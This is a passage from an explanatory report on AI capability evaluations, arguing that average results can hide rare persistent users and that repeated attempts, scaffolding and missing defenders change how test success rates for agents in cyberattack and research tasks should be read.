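Averages also hide unusual users. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. If one in 10,000 of them pushed an agent much harder than the rest, that would be about 23 people. They would hardly affect the average, but a security agency might care more about them than about everyone else.

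### Average use and the most persistent user

Most of these findings concern average results, so they don't contradict the cases in which tests underestimated agents. METR's trial measured the typical effect of AI on a programmer's working time. The maintainers judged code that an agent had submitted once. The biology trial counted how many ordinary beginners finished. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once, and can do so even if the average attempt fails.

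An agent can be too unreliable for customer service and still be able to break into a network. If it succeeds in 80% of independent attempts, it has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.8^5), which a company might require before trusting it with customers. But it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.2^5), which could be enough for a break-in.

The AI research study is harder to reconcile with the other cases, because Kirgis and colleagues were trying to find the best that agents could do. They gave the agents money, time and feedback, improved the scaffold after trial runs and extended the deadline, but the agents still failed. The models' success on automatically scored tasks seems to have overstated what even a determined user could get from them in research that depends on choosing good questions and abandoning bad ones.

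A test without defenders can overstate how often the best attackers succeed, as well as average ones, since even a skilled attacker has to avoid being caught. In a cyber test, this error may partly or wholly cancel the effect of a small token budget, which lowers the measured success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts on an undefended range and would succeed in 50% with a larger budget. If real defenders would stop half of the attacks that succeed with the larger budget, the true rate is 25%. The test's 30% is close to that only because the two errors offset each other.
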